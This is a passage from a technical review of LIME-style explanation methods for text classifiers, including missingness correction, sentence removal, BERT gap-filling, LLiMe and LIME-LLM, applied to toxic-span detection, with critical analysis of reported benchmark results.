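Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation and does not change the classifier. They take its raw class scores z, compute Wz + b, and choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a perturbed text matches the prediction on the intact one. For a two-class classifier, W and b contain only six numbers in total. The correction reduced missingness bias in images, tables and language, including medical questions given to Llama-3.1-8B in which an invented string replaced some words. It also improved LIME's sufficiency, but they tested this only on brain scans.

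The correction will probably help less with finding spans. If a classifier has a single toxicity logit z, the correction changes it to az + b. Fitting LIME to the corrected logits then multiplies every word weight by a and leaves the ranking unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing words, which could change the ranking a little. But the correction still does not depend on which words are missing, so it could not repair the example with the missing verb.

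### Removing phrases or sentences

Another approach is to remove larger units, which leaves the rest of the text more grammatical. Rychener and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either one sentence or the same number of words scattered through the passage. They measured the Wasserstein distance between BERT's CLS vectors for the original and altered passages, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The distance was 8.6 for scattered words and 4.1 for whole sentences. They also trained a program to recognise altered texts from such vectors. It did little better than guessing when a sentence was missing, except with RoBERTa, but recognised texts with five missing words much more often.

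Their sentence-based version of LIME was also better at finding the sentence that answers a question. With ten samples, its overlap with the correct sentence was 88.6 percent, against 37.7 percent for LIME with word weights summed by sentence. LIME reached 58.0 percent with 100 samples. However, the passages averaged 138 words in five sentences, and ten samples are enough to estimate five weights reasonably well but not 138. Much of the advantage may therefore have nothing to do with more natural texts. The sentence-based version also differed from LIME in removing as few sentences at a time as possible.

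A whole sentence is too large a unit for toxic spans, most of which are single words, and Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may suit tweets better. Phrases are a compromise between the two. If LIME removes "piece of crap" as one unit, "of" shares the phrase's weight and ends up in the span. But LIME then no longer shows which word in the phrase mattered, and a phrase such as "is a pathetic little troll" would put harmless words in the span. LIME's usual sampling would also still remove half the phrases on average.

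In *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features*, Angiulli, Fassetti and Nisticò (2025) extend a variant of LIME to groups of words and report richer explanations than the basic method gives. These groups have not yet been tested for how well they match the phrases people mark as toxic.

### Filling the gaps with likely words

Pham and colleagues kept LIME's random selection of words but filled each gap with BERT's most likely prediction. They used 1,000 samples per text. On film reviews, this slightly lowered token-level F1, measured against the words people had marked, from 0.568 to 0.557.

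LIME with filled gaps did better than ordinary LIME in a test called remove-and-retrain. The researchers deleted the words each method ranked highest from the reviews, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the deleted words carried more information about the label. After they removed the top 30 percent of words, accuracy was 70.8 percent with the filled-gap rankings and 77.5 percent with the ordinary ones. The new classifiers are trained on the altered texts, so those texts are not off-distribution for them. But the test measures which words are informative in general, and the original classifier may have relied on others.

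Filling gaps creates a new error when the language model predicts the original word, because LIME records the word as missing although the text still contains it. BERT predicted the original word for 49 percent of single masked tokens in film reviews and 65 percent in reading-comprehension texts. In "hot air balloons", for example, each word is almost certain given the other two. If the classifier adds up contributions from individual words and BERT restores a word in a share q of the samples where it was removed, the word's LIME weight shrinks to 1 − q times its proper size. The share will be lower when half the text is missing, but a predictable word can still get a weight near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

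### Having a language model rewrite the text

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) has a large language model write new texts that are similar to the original but include words it does not contain. The procedure ensures that the set includes examples of every class, which LIME's deletions cannot guarantee. Removing words from a harmless post, for instance, may never produce a toxic one. LLiMe also suggests edits that would change the classifier's decision.

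A paraphrase changes many things at once. If "See a shrink you pathetic troll" becomes "You might benefit from talking to someone", the toxicity score will fall, but we can't tell whether "pathetic", "troll" or the tone was responsible. A language model asked for a text of another class may also fail to produce one. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that language models wrote natural alternatives but often failed to change a BERT classifier's output.

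### LIME-LLM: filling only the masked slots

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) aims to combine natural texts with control over which words change. For each row of ones and zeros, a language model writes exactly one text, keeping every word marked 1 and replacing those marked 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 texts per explanation. The replacements should preserve the predicted label in half of these texts and reverse it in the other half. For the reversals, the procedure preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The prompt forbids replacing these with synonyms, so "terrible" should become "great", not "poor".

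The classifier then labels the new texts, and a linear model gives the word weights, as in LIME. Each new text's sample weight is the average of two measures of its similarity to the original, one based on shared words and the other on sentence meaning.

The researchers explained BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain and CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. They used only correctly classified texts, and limited CoLA to unacceptable sentences and HateXplain to hateful or offensive posts. They compared the weights with words that people had marked, using ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last row, which they did not report, shows what LIME would score if every weight had the opposite sign, which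 is 1 minus its reported score.

| | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME with signs reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |

Mihaila and colleagues report gains over LIME of 34 percent on SST-2, 87 percent on HateXplain and 135 percent on CoLA. The two larger gains depend on LIME scoring far below chance. Mihaila and colleagues attribute these low scores to broken text, because deleting a slur leaves nonsense and damaging an ungrammatical sentence gives no signal. But a method that learns nothing from its samples should score about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that LIME ranked the unmarked word above the marked one in about three quarters of the pairs, so its errors must have been consistent.

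Choosing the wrong class to explain would account for the pattern. The LIME library explains class 1 unless the user specifies another. In the usual numbering, class 1 is "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. Explaining that class would reverse the weights for all the CoLA sentences and roughly reverse them for the HateXplain posts. In SST-2, it would reverse them only for the negative half of the reviews, so the average score would be about 0.5. The reported scores fit this closely. If this error occurred, correctly signed LIME weights would beat LIME-LLM on HateXplain and CoLA.

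Settling this would require checking the code, but other results also suggest a problem. Eilertsen and colleagues report an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.747 for LIME on BERT on HateXplain, while Mihaila and colleagues report 0.234. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the text version's default corresponds to 0.25. If they entered 0.75 directly into the library, which multiplies distances by 100, a ten-word text with one word missing would get a sample weight below one ten-billionth.

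LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients, which LIME's possible sign error doesn't affect, is much smaller, between 1.6 and 5.8 points. Integrated Gradients had a larger area under the precision–recall curve on SST-2 (0.483 to 0.425) and a slightly larger one on HateXplain. With 50 texts per dataset, small differences could easily be due to chance.

Unlike the other methods, LIME-LLM also had help from rationales. The researchers refined its prompts on 50 training examples per dataset in which the important words were marked, by people for HateXplain and by a language model for the other two. The final test used different texts, but the prompts could still reflect what kind of word people mark.

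Mihaila and colleagues describe their results as fidelity, but agreement with people's marks measures plausibility. Restricting the test to correct predictions does not make it a measure of fidelity, since a classifier can reach the right label through the wrong words. The explanations also depend partly on the language model, since the scores changed with it even though the BERT classifier stayed the same. On HateXplain, ROC-AUC was 0.550 with GPT-4.1 and 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash.

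Even the hybrid sample weights have weaker support than the paper suggests. They came first only on HateXplain, although the paper says that they consistently improve the results. Weights based on shared words alone did better on CoLA, scoring 0.622, and weights based on sentence meaning alone did better on SST-2, scoring 0.697.

Twenty texts are also few for fitting a linear model. An SST sentence has about 20 tokens, so there are about as many unknown weights as observations, and the penalty determines which of the many equally well-fitting solutions the regression returns.

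LIME-LLM is practical for short texts. It needed one language model call per explanation and took about 58 minutes for all 150 texts. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours, and failed to explain 86 percent of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked paraphrases of abuse. The performance of LIME-LLM on long texts is unknown.

### Replacement words bring their own meaning

Every method that writes fluent replacements has the problem that the new word can also influence the classifier. Suppose that "moron" adds 2.0 to a classifier's toxicity logit in "My neighbour is a moron". The table shows how much the logit falls when various replacements, with invented contributions, take its place.

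| Replacement | Its own contribution | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| plumber | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| fool | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| saint | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The weight therefore measures the effect of replacing a word rather than removing it. LIME-LLM deliberately strengthens this effect. Its requests for texts that keep the label encourage replacements like "fool", while its requests for texts that reverse the label encourage ones like "saint". A word's weight then depends partly on which request it was masked for. "Plumber" would be the ideal replacement here, but the only way to know whether a word is neutral for a classifier is to test it on that classifier.

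Averaging over many replacements makes the weight less dependent on any one of them, but it does not help if the likely replacements all resemble the original. This can hide the errors a developer most needs to find. For example, a language model may replace "Jewish" with "Muslim" in "My Jewish neighbour is an idiot". If the classifier reacts to any mention of a religious group, its output stays high and "Jewish" gets a weight near zero. The mask token would have produced a less natural sentence but shown that the classifier relies on the word.
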